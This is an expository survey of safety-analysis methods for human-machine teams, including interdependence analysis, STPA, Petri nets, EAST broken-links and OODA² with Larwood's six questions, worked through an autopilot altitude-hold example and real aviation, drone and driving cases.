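The method is interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014. The analyst fills in a table showing where one party's work depends on the other's and what has to pass between them. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, describe three properties that a team member needs if others are to depend on it:

- Observability: others can see the relevant parts of its state and of what it has registered about the task and the surroundings.
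- Predictability: others can anticipate its actions well enough to plan their own.
- Directability: others can influence what it does, through a command or through something milder, such as a suggestion or a warning.

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its app shows the owner a map of clean and dirty areas and how long a job will take, and lets the owner schedule the next one. The three properties apply in both directions, so designers also have to consider what the machine can detect about the person.

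The analysis has six steps:

1. Divide the work into tasks, as in hierarchical task analysis.
2. List the capacities each task needs, such as sensing something, judging it or moving a control.
3. Choose one party as the performer and rate its ability in each capacity.
4. Rate how far the other party could support it.
5. Exchange the parties and rate them again, if the other arrangement is possible.
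6. Wherever support is useful or necessary, write down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for the performer and the supporter.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
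| Orange | Can do part of it | Help is necessary |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Here is the altitude-hold example with the autopilot as performer and the pilot as supporter.

| Capacity | Autopilot | Pilot | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the aircraft level | Yellow: only up to 100% of control travel | Orange: must fly after that | The pilot can take over at any time (directability) | Yes |
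| Measure control travel | Green | Red: has no instrument for it | The autopilot displays the figure (observability) | No |
| Forecast when the travel will run out | Green, with one added calculation | Red: lacks the figure | The autopilot displays the minutes left (predictability) | No |
| Recognise ice as the cause | Red: registers only the effort | Orange: can look outside when not busy | The pilot can enter "ice" (observability of what the pilot knows) | No |

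The calculation for the forecast is easy:

*minutes left = (100 − control travel) ÷ rise per minute*

At minute 4 this gives (100 − 60) ÷ 5 = 8 minutes.

Designers can easily overlook the requirement to display these figures, because the autopilot works without them. Johnson and Vera distinguish required dependence, as when one party cannot start until another delivers something, from opportunistic dependence, in which help improves the work but the work can continue without it. They class warnings and progress reports as opportunistic. For most of the flight, the display of control travel is also opportunistic, and a test of whether the autopilot holds altitude would not reveal that the display is missing. By minute 12 the flight depends on the display, and it is too late to add one.

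An analyst can also use the table to count the ways to do each task. A capacity that only one party has is a single point of failure. Only the autopilot can measure control travel, for instance, so nobody can correct a wrong measurement.

Nagy and Miller worked through an invented case in which robots leave a truck and deliver packages. They listed seven ways the operator could take part through a screen, such as checking the recipient by eye, cancelling a delivery or steering the robot by hand. An operator could use these to stop a robot from handing a package to the wrong person, but only while looking at the screen. The colours rate what a person can do in principle, not whether that person will be free to do it.

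### STPA: from an unsafe action back to missing feedback

While interdependence analysis starts from the work as it should go, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the harm and works backwards. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works, so it suits a flight on which the autopilot performed as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

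The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss is a result that people want to avoid, such as a death, property damage or a failed mission. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), a set of training slides from Sassofia, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case environmental conditions. In the altitude-hold example, the loss is a crash, and the hazard is an aircraft in flight that nobody is controlling.

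The next step is the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, in which commands run down and feedback runs up. The pilot is above the autopilot, which is above the control surfaces. The pilot can set an altitude, engage the autopilot or take over. The autopilot receives the position of the control surfaces (the control travel), but the pilot receives only the altitude and the words "altitude hold".

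In the third step, the analyst goes through each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the pilot's command "take over", they are:

| How the command could be unsafe | In the altitude-hold example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot leaves the autopilot on as control travel approaches 100% |
| Given | The pilot takes over with ample margin while too busy to fly by hand |
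| Given too early or too late | The pilot takes over after the autopilot has disconnected |
| Applied for too short or too long a time | The pilot hands control back while ice is still building up |

The last step is to explain why a competent pilot might do any of these things. In STPA, every controller, human or machine, has a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. Feedback keeps this picture up to date, so the analyst checks whether the feedback could be missing, late, wrong or open to misreading. In the example, the pilot leaves the autopilot on because the margin was ample at the start and no feedback has since changed the pilot's process model. The analyst uses this causal scenario to derive the requirement that the autopilot must display its control travel to the pilot while it is engaged.

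The process model serves the same purpose as the user model that Rushby and Combéfis used, but the analyst writes it in ordinary words. It can therefore cover a whole organisation, including managers and maintenance crews, although no program can check it exhaustively.

Adding feedback does not always fix a communication gap. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of an operator who must approve the plans that software proposes for a fleet of drones. The unsafe action is approving a plan too late for it to serve the mission. In one causal scenario, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. More messages would make this worse, and the remedy is to limit how often the software may propose a change.

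### Controllers that share or exchange authority

A standard STPA table covers one controller's command at a time. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, introduces STPA-Teaming, which extends the method to combinations of commands from several controllers.

If each of *n* controllers can give or withhold each of *m* commands, there are 2^(*nm*) combinations. Two controllers with two commands have 16, and three controllers with four commands have 4,096. Kopeikin's algorithm groups these combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. The analyst also compares the order in which controllers start and stop.

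The method looks for four kinds of trouble with authority. The altitude-hold example can illustrate each of them.

| Trouble | In the altitude-hold example |
|---|---|
| Gap | The autopilot has disconnected and the pilot is not flying |
| Overlap | The pilot pulls on the controls while the autopilot is still engaged |
| Transfer | The autopilot stops flying before the pilot starts |
| Mismatch | The pilot reduces power to descend while the autopilot holds the altitude |

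The danger comes from the combination, as in the joint run of the pilot and autopilot models, where a disconnection does no harm if the pilot is ready to fly. Two controllers can also endanger a third party, as happened over Überlingen in 2002, when a crew received opposite instructions from air traffic control and the aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

The analyst then looks for causes of each unsafe combination in nine features of teamwork. Some concern authority, which members may share, hand over or redistribute during a mission. Others concern who belongs to the team and which links between members are working at the time. The feature closest to a communication gap is cognitive alignment, Kopeikin's term for agreement between the controllers' process models.

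Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that already had a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had not. This is good evidence that the extension adds something to a competent analysis, but weaker evidence of how much, because anyone who examines a system a second time has an advantage over the first analyst. There is also no accident record to compare the new factors with. Kopeikin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet fielded any of the aviation concepts they listed as intended to use this kind of teamwork. They had sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, and those in systems not yet in service tended to have more of the nine features than those in systems already in use. They cautioned that the sample does not represent all systems.

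A second thesis from Leveson's group applied STPA-Teaming to laser communication between aircraft, in which each must keep a narrow beam on the other. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop found ways that poor coordination, as well as component failure, could break the link. The design was still at an early concept stage, when changes cost least.

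### Drone operators in Norway

Another extension, STPA-Coordination, comes from Kip Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis. The analyst checks nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied it to a five-day course at which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment certifies drone operators.

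Trainees on the course managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched the scene, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts ended one session early, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

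The study found three main problems:

- Trainees sometimes misjudged whether a colleague was giving an order or speaking as an equal, especially when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks.
- Alerts such as "new detection" worked, but sometimes overwhelmed trainees, who then missed cues or responded late.
- The drones' fallback procedures performed reliably when the radio link dropped or a battery ran low. Even so, trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would give priority to and whether it would continue its task.

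In the third problem, as in the altitude-hold example, the machine did what its designers intended, but the people responsible for it could not predict its behaviour. The first problem is between two people, so an analyst who models "the operator" as a single party could miss it.

Stensrud and colleagues proposed clearer displays of task status and command authority, and training scenarios built around the difficulties they had seen. They concluded that the resulting design rules and training directly improved predictability and clarity of authority, but they give no before-and-after measurements. The analysis was done because observers had already noticed coordination trouble. The study therefore shows that STPA-Coordination can turn problems from real flights into design requirements, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would have predicted those problems.

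### Petri nets: when one side gets stuck

STPA relies on a person to imagine each scenario. A Petri net is a formal model that can expose some conflicts over authority mechanically. It consists of places, which stand for conditions, and transitions, which stand for events. A token in a place means that the condition holds. A transition can fire only if each of its input places has enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the output places. If *M*(*p*) is the number of tokens in place *p*, transition *t* can fire when

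*M*(*p*) ≥ *in*(*p*, *t*) for every place *p*,

and afterwards

*M*′(*p*) = *M*(*p*) − *in*(*p*, *t*) + *out*(*p*, *t*),

where *in* and *out* are the numbers of tokens that *t* takes from *p* and adds to it.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, model the operator and the machine as two agents that can both act on the same aircraft. A conflict occurs when their actions push it towards different states and this matters for safety or the mission. The agents may have contradictory goals, compete for a limited resource such as thrust, or have the same goal but different information, which is a knowledge conflict. For example, if both have a target altitude of 5,000 feet, but one has a reading of 6,000 feet and the other 4,000, the first will descend and the second will climb.

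Pizziol and colleagues' first real case is the MD-88 climb that Rushby had analysed. They modelled only what each party did and had the right to do, leaving out the pilot's beliefs. In their net, the aircraft can level off at the target altitude only if there is a token in the place "capture armed" or the place "levelling off". The autopilot emptied the first and the pilot's new vertical speed emptied the second, so the transition to level flight could not fire.

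The second case happened by chance in July 2011, during a test of Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory Onera. The helicopter's software was to fly to waypoint alpha in phase 1, to beta in phase 2 and to gamma in phase 3. A safety pilot on the ground could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, but the software received no signal from this switch.

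| Event | Phase in the software | Phase the people expected | Who was flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ressac heads for alpha | 1 | 1 | Software |
| Rain begins and the safety pilot takes over | 1 | 1 | Safety pilot |
| The safety pilot happens to fly over alpha | 2 | 1 | Safety pilot |
| The rain stops and the safety pilot hands control back | 2 | 1 | Software |

Ressac then headed for beta. The people expected it to resume its flight to alpha, so they took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic. About a dozen other team members were there, some checking the progress of the mission plan, but nobody interpreted its behaviour correctly.

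In the Petri net, the message "alpha reached" moves the people's procedure to phase 2 only while the automation is flying. The software sent the message during manual flight, so it had no effect, and the software would never send it again. This left the people's side of the net stuck in phase 1. Pizziol and colleagues call this a deadlock, meaning that at least one transition can no longer fire. (Stricter definitions require the whole net to be stuck.) Searching for deadlocks is useful because an analyst could hardly list in advance every way two agents' understanding of the situation might differ.

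The people did not learn that the software had changed phase, and the software had no data showing that a person was flying. The software's rules allowed a phase change only under automatic flight, so a signal from the switch could have prevented the confusion without anyone reading a display.

Pizziol and colleagues generalize the two cases into a pattern called a hidden transition, in which one agent changes a shared state and the other cannot detect it. To remedy this, designers can either require both agents to make the change together or have the first agent inform the second. Informing is less certain to work if the second agent is a person, who may miss or misread the message. The net can represent this with an uncertain token, which means that the person may or may not know about the change.

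The altitude-hold example contains a hidden transition too. The pilot's transition "take over" needs a token in the place "cue received", and the autopilot's disconnection does not put one there. A horn at minute 12 would supply the token and end the deadlock, even though it would sound too late, because this kind of net represents the order of events but not their duration.

Both real cases were known before anyone drew the nets, which include only the relevant modes and events. Pizziol and colleagues left in-flight conflict detection and simulator tests for later work.

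### How far rules of thumb go

Few design teams have time for all of this, and some use general guidance instead. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, published in 2018 by the US non-profit MITRE, gives engineers questions to ask future users and general requirements to adapt, grouped under themes such as observability, predictability and directability. An engineer who interviews pilots could therefore arrive at some of the requirements that an interdependence table would produce, if the pilots think to mention the right things.

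Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen rules of thumb, grouped by what a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, take another's perspective and coordinate. They drew on 120 articles and revised the rules in two rounds. In the first, eight practitioners used the rules to evaluate five designs. In the second, another thirteen each scored two technologies on a scale from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied). Both rounds improved the wording and the process, but neither measured whether displays that follow the rules prevent errors.

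Two of the rules apply to the altitude-hold display. The first is to match the display to the situation's complexity and uncertainty. A number, an icon or a pop-up alert is enough when little can change, but an uncertain situation calls for a graph that is always visible. The second is to show each figure with its past and expected future values. Jalaeian and colleagues illustrate this with a marathon runner in hospital, whose healthy but low resting heart rate keeps setting off an alarm. For the autopilot, the two rules suggest a line that climbs from 40% and continues, dotted, to 100% at minute 12. This design is better than the single figure in the interdependence table, and an experienced designer might think of it in an afternoon.

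But the designer must first realise that control travel belongs on the display. Someone scoring the existing screen may rate its clear, uncluttered "altitude hold" highly. Rules of thumb are most useful for judging what is already on a screen, or for deciding how to present a fact once an analyst has found that the operator needs it. To find what is missing, the analyst needs a method that starts from the work, such as interdependence analysis, or from the harm, such as STPA.

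### Do role tables only record the analyst's opinion?

Two analysts could fill in the same table differently. Nagy and Miller accept that the colours are subjective. They defend the method by arguing that it makes the analyst consider each interaction carefully, which is a modest defence because a careful analyst can still be wrong.

The objection applies to some cells more than others. Analysts must judge whether a busy pilot can be relied on to notice ice, and raising that rating from orange to green would change the table. However, the main finding of the altitude-hold table depends on whether the cockpit has an instrument for control travel, which anyone can check against the drawings, so no reasonable change to the colours would overturn it. An analyst can test every finding by changing the doubtful ratings and noting which conclusions change.

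An omitted row is more serious than a disputed rating, because nobody will discuss it. Harrington warns in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that STPA analysts without much expertise in human factors may miss critical unsafe interactions. Her 2025 thesis gives them a process for using human factors concepts to look for causal scenarios, which she demonstrated on over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States.

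A second analyst helps too. Suppose each of two analysts has a 70% chance of spotting a particular gap. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. The true figure is probably lower, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. For that reason, a pilot and a software engineer would make a better pair than two engineers.

Analysts may also lack the information to fill in a cell, and then a blank is more useful than a guess. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to an AI coding agent working inside a leading AI lab, using only public information. For each method, the paper identifies where that information runs out and what the lab would have to disclose for the analysis to continue.

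Even a cell marked "requirement met" can mislead, since it may mean only that the designers provided a message. That message may have to pass through a sensor, several programs, a screen and a colleague to reach the person who must act, and it can get lost at any of them.

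## Information flows: finding what never reaches the operator

To find where a message can get lost, an analyst needs a map of who holds which information and who passes it to whom. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method that the human factors researcher Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2005, provides this map as three networks. In each network, nodes stand for things such as people or tasks, and links join related nodes.

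### Three networks of one system

In the task network, the nodes are activities, and a link joins two activities if one depends on the other. In the social network, the nodes are agents, which can be people, machines or organisations, and a link means that one agent passes information to another. In the information network, the nodes are pieces of information, such as "altitude" or "ice", and links join the pieces that people use together.

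Analysts draw the networks from interviews, observation, procedures or recordings of people at work. *Distributed Cognition on the road*, by Banks, Stanton and colleagues, describes a simple rule for the information network. The analyst picks out the pieces of information in what operators say and links any that occur in the same sentence. If a pilot says "I'm checking the altitude because of the ice", the analyst links "altitude" to "ice". Unlike the task models that a computer can run, the resulting network has no rules for when an activity starts or ends.

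The analyst then combines the three networks by labelling each piece of information with the agents that hold it and grouping the pieces by the tasks that use them. In the altitude-hold example, "altitude" would have both the pilot's and the autopilot's labels, but "control travel" would have only the autopilot's.

To identify the most prominent nodes, analysts calculate a measure called sociometric status. In a network of *g* nodes, the status of node *i* is

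*status(i) = (messages i sends + messages i receives) ÷ (g − 1)*

If the analyst has no record of how often agents communicate, each link counts as one message. Under Stanton's rule, a node is "key" if its status is more than one standard deviation above the network's average. A failure at a key node could affect many others. But status measures the amount of traffic, not its importance, so a fire alarm that sounds once in ten years would have a very low status.

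### Breaking the links

Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, turned these maps into a way of looking for trouble in advance. Most methods of predicting human error begin with a list of error types. Stanton and Harvey begin instead from the premise that most accidents, if not all, happen at least partly because information did not pass between agents or tasks. Their broken-links method works as follows:

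1. Choose one link in the social or task network.
2. Use the combined network to look up which information should pass along it.
3. For each piece, suppose that it does not get through, and write down the resulting risk.
4. Write down a way to prevent or reduce that risk.
5. Restore the link and go on to the next one.

The analyst does not break links in the information network. Stanton and Harvey reason that information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it.

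Researchers had already applied the idea to past accidents. In 1989 an airliner crashed at Kegworth in England after its crew shut down the wrong engine. A later network analysis identified the broken link between the engine vibration indicator and the pilots as one cause.

An analyst who finds a broken link still has to work out why the information failed to arrive. Stanton and Harvey also cite the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which a train driver passed a red signal, as a case of signals failing to communicate. That description would fit whether the signal was dark, hidden, ambiguous or overlooked, and each of these problems needs a different remedy. The five conditions for adequate disclosure can help the analyst establish what is wrong with a risky link.

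### The Hawk jet and the frigate

Stanton and Harvey tried their method on a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets imitate missiles. The jets fly low over the sea towards a frigate so that its gunners and radar operators can practise defending against an attack. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the sea very accurately, so flying it this low takes great skill. In 2000 one of the jets struck the sea. No one died, but the navy raised the minimum height. It raised it again after less experienced military pilots joined a programme that had relied on veteran civilians.

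The analysts interviewed one expert twice, read official documents and drew the networks with the expert's comments.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Key nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 7 agents | 19 | The pilot |
| Task | 10 tasks | 12 | Controlling the aircraft safely; issuing the risk assessment |
| Information | 25 pieces | 50 | Altitude, the absence of a radar altimeter, missile simulation, boundaries, safety, risk to life |

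The pilot receives information from all six other agents. The pilot's status is 1.33, so by the formula the pilot sends information to two of them ((6 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.33). One of those two is the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life. The sea, which also counts as an agent, provides information to four others and receives none.

Stanton and Harvey broke all 31 social and task links and identified 137 risks, or between four and five per link. These are four of them:

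| Broken link | Information lost | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duty holder to pilot | Boundaries | Pilots do not know the limits on their operations |
| Pilot to duty holder | Near misses | The duty holder does not learn of incidents in flight |
| Issuing the risk assessment to revising the safe altitude | Likelihood of the risk | The assessment does not lead to a new safe altitude |
| Controlling the aircraft to training the navy | Altitude | The jet's height does not match a missile's |

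The last two rows conflict. A higher safe altitude protects the pilot, but it means the frigate's crew train against an attacker that flies higher than a real missile would. This leaves them less prepared for a real attack, so the navy had moved some of the risk from the pilot to the crew. Anyone who assessed only the pilot's risk would have seen the change purely as an improvement.

However, the study's own history of the exercise already mentions poorer training as a possible result of the higher minimum, so the networks did not uncover this trade-off. The method's contribution was to put both effects into one table. The only outside support for the rest of the table is the expert's remark that pilots differ in what they consider a near miss and so in what they report. Stanton and Harvey claim only "some face validity" for this.

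The total of 137 depends on how many pieces of information the analyst assigned to each link, and it counts a trivial risk the same as a fatal one, so it does not measure danger either. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2024) applied the method to an imagined AI system that manages a road network and identified 363 risks, but this does not mean the road system is more than twice as dangerous as the Hawk exercise.

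Stanton and Harvey broke one link at a time and left combinations for future research. Their 31 links form 465 pairs, so testing every pair would mean fifteen times as many cases. But many safeguards are second routes for the same information, and breaking one link at a time will make a message with two routes look safe even if one event could cut both.

### Drivers who look away

Banks and Stanton studied drivers of automated cars, whose role changes from driving to monitoring as the car does more. They built the three networks from a hierarchical task analysis of driving and from what drivers had said aloud in an earlier study. They then broke links to represent a driver briefly doing something else, and found that even this can dramatically change the structure of the system.

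A person who is only monitoring a car contributes by receiving information, while a person driving it also steers, brakes and accelerates. A glance at a phone therefore removes almost everything the person monitoring does for the team. When the San Antonio driver looked at his navigation screen, only the car was still receiving information about the road ahead, and its cruise control did not slow for stopped vehicles at that speed. The network analysis helps explain why such a short lapse matters, but it cannot provide the probability of a crash.

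For *Contrasting models of driver behaviour in emergencies using retrospective verbalisations*, Banks and Stanton asked drivers to describe their thinking after an emergency in a simulator. The steps between noticing a hazard and responding to it were similar at different levels of automation, but the links between those steps were significantly weaker when the car did more of the driving. These findings rely on what drivers remembered, which may differ from what they thought at the time.

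Banks and colleagues compared today's road system with a future one in which vehicles are automated and exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. Both networks have 13 agents, including control rooms, radio stations and emergency services.

| Agent | Status today | Status with connected, automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Traffic control-room operator | 1.17 | 1.17 |

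In the future network, the vehicle goes from 10 incoming and outgoing links to 20 and becomes the most prominent agent. The driver goes from 8 to 12, so automation gives the driver more connections to keep up with. "System mode" and "feedback" also move into the ten most prominent pieces of information. The paper gives a total of 45 links for this network, but its status and density figures imply 57. Researchers drew the network and four experts reviewed it, but no such road system exists yet to check it against.

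Distraction is also difficult to model because a link can disappear from one second to the next. *Analysing dynamic work systems using DynEAST* (2022) points out that ordinary EAST treats every link as always available, so an analyst could change the timing of every message and still get the same network. DynEAST divides the work into slices and draws a separate network for each. The researchers tried it on a night of railway maintenance in Australia, when an observer followed the officer who arranged protection for the work sites. Their 40 slices included seven agents and 37 pieces of information in all. In the altitude-hold example, slicing would show that the link from the autopilot to the aircraft's controls disappears at minute 12 while the pilot's links stay the same.

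### Two decision cycles in one diagram

EAST covers a whole organisation but leaves out what each agent does with a message. The OODA loop is a method for examining this more closely. It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied dogfights and described decisions as a repeating cycle in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. Orienting means working out from experience what the observations mean.

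Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* gives machines a loop that matches the human one (observe, orient, decide, act), with sensors for observing and software for the other steps. The two loops can run side by side, exchanging occasional messages, or they can interlock so that one party observes the other's action. Blaha considers interlocking loops essential where people experience the world only through a machine, as satellite controllers do. It then helps people to know what the machine has decided as well as what it has done.

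LaMonica, Drnec and Miller (2022) used paired loops to analyse teams in military aviation command and control. Their OODA² diagrams give the person and the machine a cycle each, possibly running at very different speeds, with arrows where information passes between them. This is the altitude-hold example at minute 8:

| Stage | Autopilot | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Altitude; 80% of control travel in use | Altitude; "altitude hold" |
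| Orient | The aircraft is starting to sink | Everything is normal |
| Decide | Use more control travel | Leave the autopilot on |
| Act | Move the controls | Talk to air traffic control |

One arrow runs from the pilot to the autopilot and carries the chosen altitude. Another runs from the autopilot to the pilot's "observe" stage and carries the words "altitude hold", but no arrow carries the 80%.

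### Six questions about a machine's output

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, thought OODA² diagrams were a good foundation but lacked a systematic way to find failures and follow their effects. ("Left shifting" means moving an analysis to an earlier stage of a project.) They added a procedure with five steps:

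1. Draw the activities of person and machine in parallel lanes, for example as an OODA² diagram.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each arrow.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step they suggest looking at each arrow in two ways. The first concerns what the designer intended and what the user does. People may use the output as intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it (disuse). The second consists of six questions about the machine:

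| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is the machine to produce an acceptable output? |
| Bias | Is there a lasting pattern in the unacceptable outputs? |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? |
| Uncertainty | How does the machine deal with doubtful inputs, and does it report its own confidence? |
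| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operating envelope and just beyond it? |

Some of these questions overlap, but their answers can differ for the same machine. A light that is green above 50% and red below it can be accurate but unstable, because it flickers whenever the reading hovers around 50%. Designers can stop the flicker with hysteresis, so that the light needs a bigger change to switch back than it needed to switch. Language models score low on constancy because they are designed to randomise their outputs. Larwood and colleagues cite one type of machine learning as an example of poor robustness. It works like a lookup table, so it has no entry for a situation that did not occur in training.

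The worked example is an invented air traffic control system in which an AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

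They examine the arrow from the AI's recommendation to the controller's "observe" stage and list three ways it can fail: the recommended sequence keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long. They then trace the second failure in both directions.

| Direction | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Back to the causes | Data at the edge of the operating envelope (robustness); a sequence that changes after small changes in the input (stability) |
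| Forward, the first time | The controller gets no benefit from the AI |
| Forward, after many times | The controller stops looking at recommendations (disuse), or accepts them without understanding them (misuse) |

One suggested remedy is to notify the controller when conditions approach the edge of the operating envelope, though Larwood and colleagues warn that the edge may be hard to detect. Another is to watch for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of recommendations.

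This procedure covers failures that breaking links misses. Breaking a link removes the message completely, whereas the AI's recommendation arrives every time but still doesn't help. The evidence for the procedure is weaker than for EAST, because Larwood and colleagues invented the system and chose which failures to discuss. They also give no fixed method for the tracing step, since how to do it depends on the system.

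### Looking for the missing control-travel message

The altitude-hold example is a fair test because we already know that the pilot needs information about the control travel and doesn't get it. For the broken-links method, a small social network with seven links is enough. Its agents are the pilot, the autopilot, the display and the aircraft.

| Link | Information | If it does not get through |
|---|---|---|
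| Pilot to autopilot | Chosen altitude | The autopilot holds the wrong altitude |
| Autopilot to aircraft | Control movements | The aircraft drifts |
| Aircraft to autopilot | Altitude; control travel | The autopilot cannot hold altitude, or does not register its limit |
| Aircraft to display | Altitude | The display shows an old altitude |
| Autopilot to display | Mode | The display still reads "altitude hold" after a disconnection |
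| Display to pilot | Altitude; mode | The pilot misses a drift or a mode change |
| Aircraft to pilot | Motion | The pilot does not feel the aircraft going out of control |

The fifth row succeeds in exposing the unannounced disconnection, but the remedy it suggests, an alarm at minute 12, would come too late. The table misses an earlier, more useful message, which would tell the pilot about control travel. It lists control travel only once, as information sent to the autopilot, so none of the nine possible losses covers the pilot never receiving it.

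Sociometric status doesn't reveal the missing information either. The pilot has three links and there are three other agents, so the pilot's status is 1. Adding control travel to the display would only use existing links, so with each link counted once, every agent's status would stay the same.

The six questions do better. Here are the answers for the autopilot and the words "altitude hold" on its display:

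| Property | Answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct for 12 minutes, then wrong |
| Bias | Every error is in the reassuring direction |
| Variability | None: the same conditions produce the same words |
| Stability | No change in control travel, large or small, affects the words |
| Uncertainty | The display has no measure of confidence |
| Robustness | The autopilot holds altitude perfectly up to 100% of control travel, then stops completely |

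The robustness answer should alarm the analyst. It traces back to the control travel. One of Larwood and colleagues' remedies for this kind of failure is a notification near the limit, which the pilot doesn't get. Detecting the limit is easy in this case because the autopilot already registers the control travel.

The stability question then helps check the new message. Suppose the "low margin" lamp lights at 80% of control travel, and gusts make the travel swing between 79% and 81%. The lamp would flicker, and the pilot might dismiss it as faulty. With hysteresis, it could light at 80% and go out only below 70%.

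But the analyst could ask these questions only because the autopilot displayed something. The second step collects the arrows already in the diagram, so if a machine sends the operator nothing, there is no arrow to examine. The 737 MAX had no display for MCAS, so an analyst working from the cockpit design might have found little to ask about.

### Can an analyst break a link that nobody drew?

As a procedure, the broken-links method cannot find an information flow that the analyst has not drawn, because it examines only combinations of sender, receiver and information that someone has already drawn. Care at the breaking stage does not make up for an earlier omission.

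Stanton and Harvey accept part of this. They write that nobody can know whether an EAST analysis is exhaustive, because the people who supplied the information may have failed to notice, report or record some connections. This is hard to reconcile with their description of broken links as a structured way to identify "all of the risks" in a system.

Their own study suggests a way around the problem. One of the six key pieces of information in the Hawk network is the absence of a radar altimeter, which was included because the expert knew that pilots needed the instrument and did not have it. Analysts can likewise map the communication that the work requires instead of the communication that takes place, and they will find that some of the links are already broken.

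The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, another of Stanton and Harvey's examples, capsized in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The bridge had no indicator for the doors, so a network based on the ship's equipment would not have linked the two. But a captain asked what the bridge crew must know before sailing would surely have mentioned the doors.

A more mechanical approach is to check every blank in the network. The Hawk network has seven agents, which gives 42 possible one-way links, and 25 pieces of information, so there are 1,050 possible combinations. Most are pointless, such as those that send information to the sea. Even the small altitude-hold network has 63 blanks, and the analyst would still have to recognise the few that matter. Checking blanks also cannot reveal information that is not in the network, such as the number of minutes left before the autopilot reaches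 its limit, which nobody has calculated.

### Starting from what the operator needs

Before drawing any network, the analyst goes through the operator's decisions and lists what the operator must know to make each one. The analyst then checks whether that information arrives. Any unmet need may be a communication gap.

The order of work matters. An analyst who looks at the cockpit first will tend to write down what the displays already show, and the list will then find nothing missing. For the altitude-hold pilot, the list might look like this:

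| Decision | Information needed | Who has it or could have it | Does it reach the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft at the right height? | Altitude | Aircraft's instruments | Yes |
| Should the autopilot stay on? | Control travel in use | Autopilot | No |
| How soon must I take over? | Minutes left | Autopilot, with one added calculation | No |
| Should we leave this cloud? | Ice on the wings | Pilot, by looking outside | Only if the pilot is free to look |
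| Must I fly by hand now? | Autopilot has disconnected | Autopilot | No, the display stays the same |

Three of the five needs go unmet, and a fourth is met only some of the time. Interdependence analysis found some of the same gaps by examining what each party can do, and STPA found the missing feedback by working backwards from a crash. The needs list is quicker than either method and supplies what an EAST network lacks.

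Engineers already list the information that tasks require, but for other purposes. *Task Analysis*, a paper on model-based design of systems around their users, describes a procedure for dividing a mission into functions, assigning each function to the operator or the system, and then recording these needs for every task. A search for gaps could start from those records.

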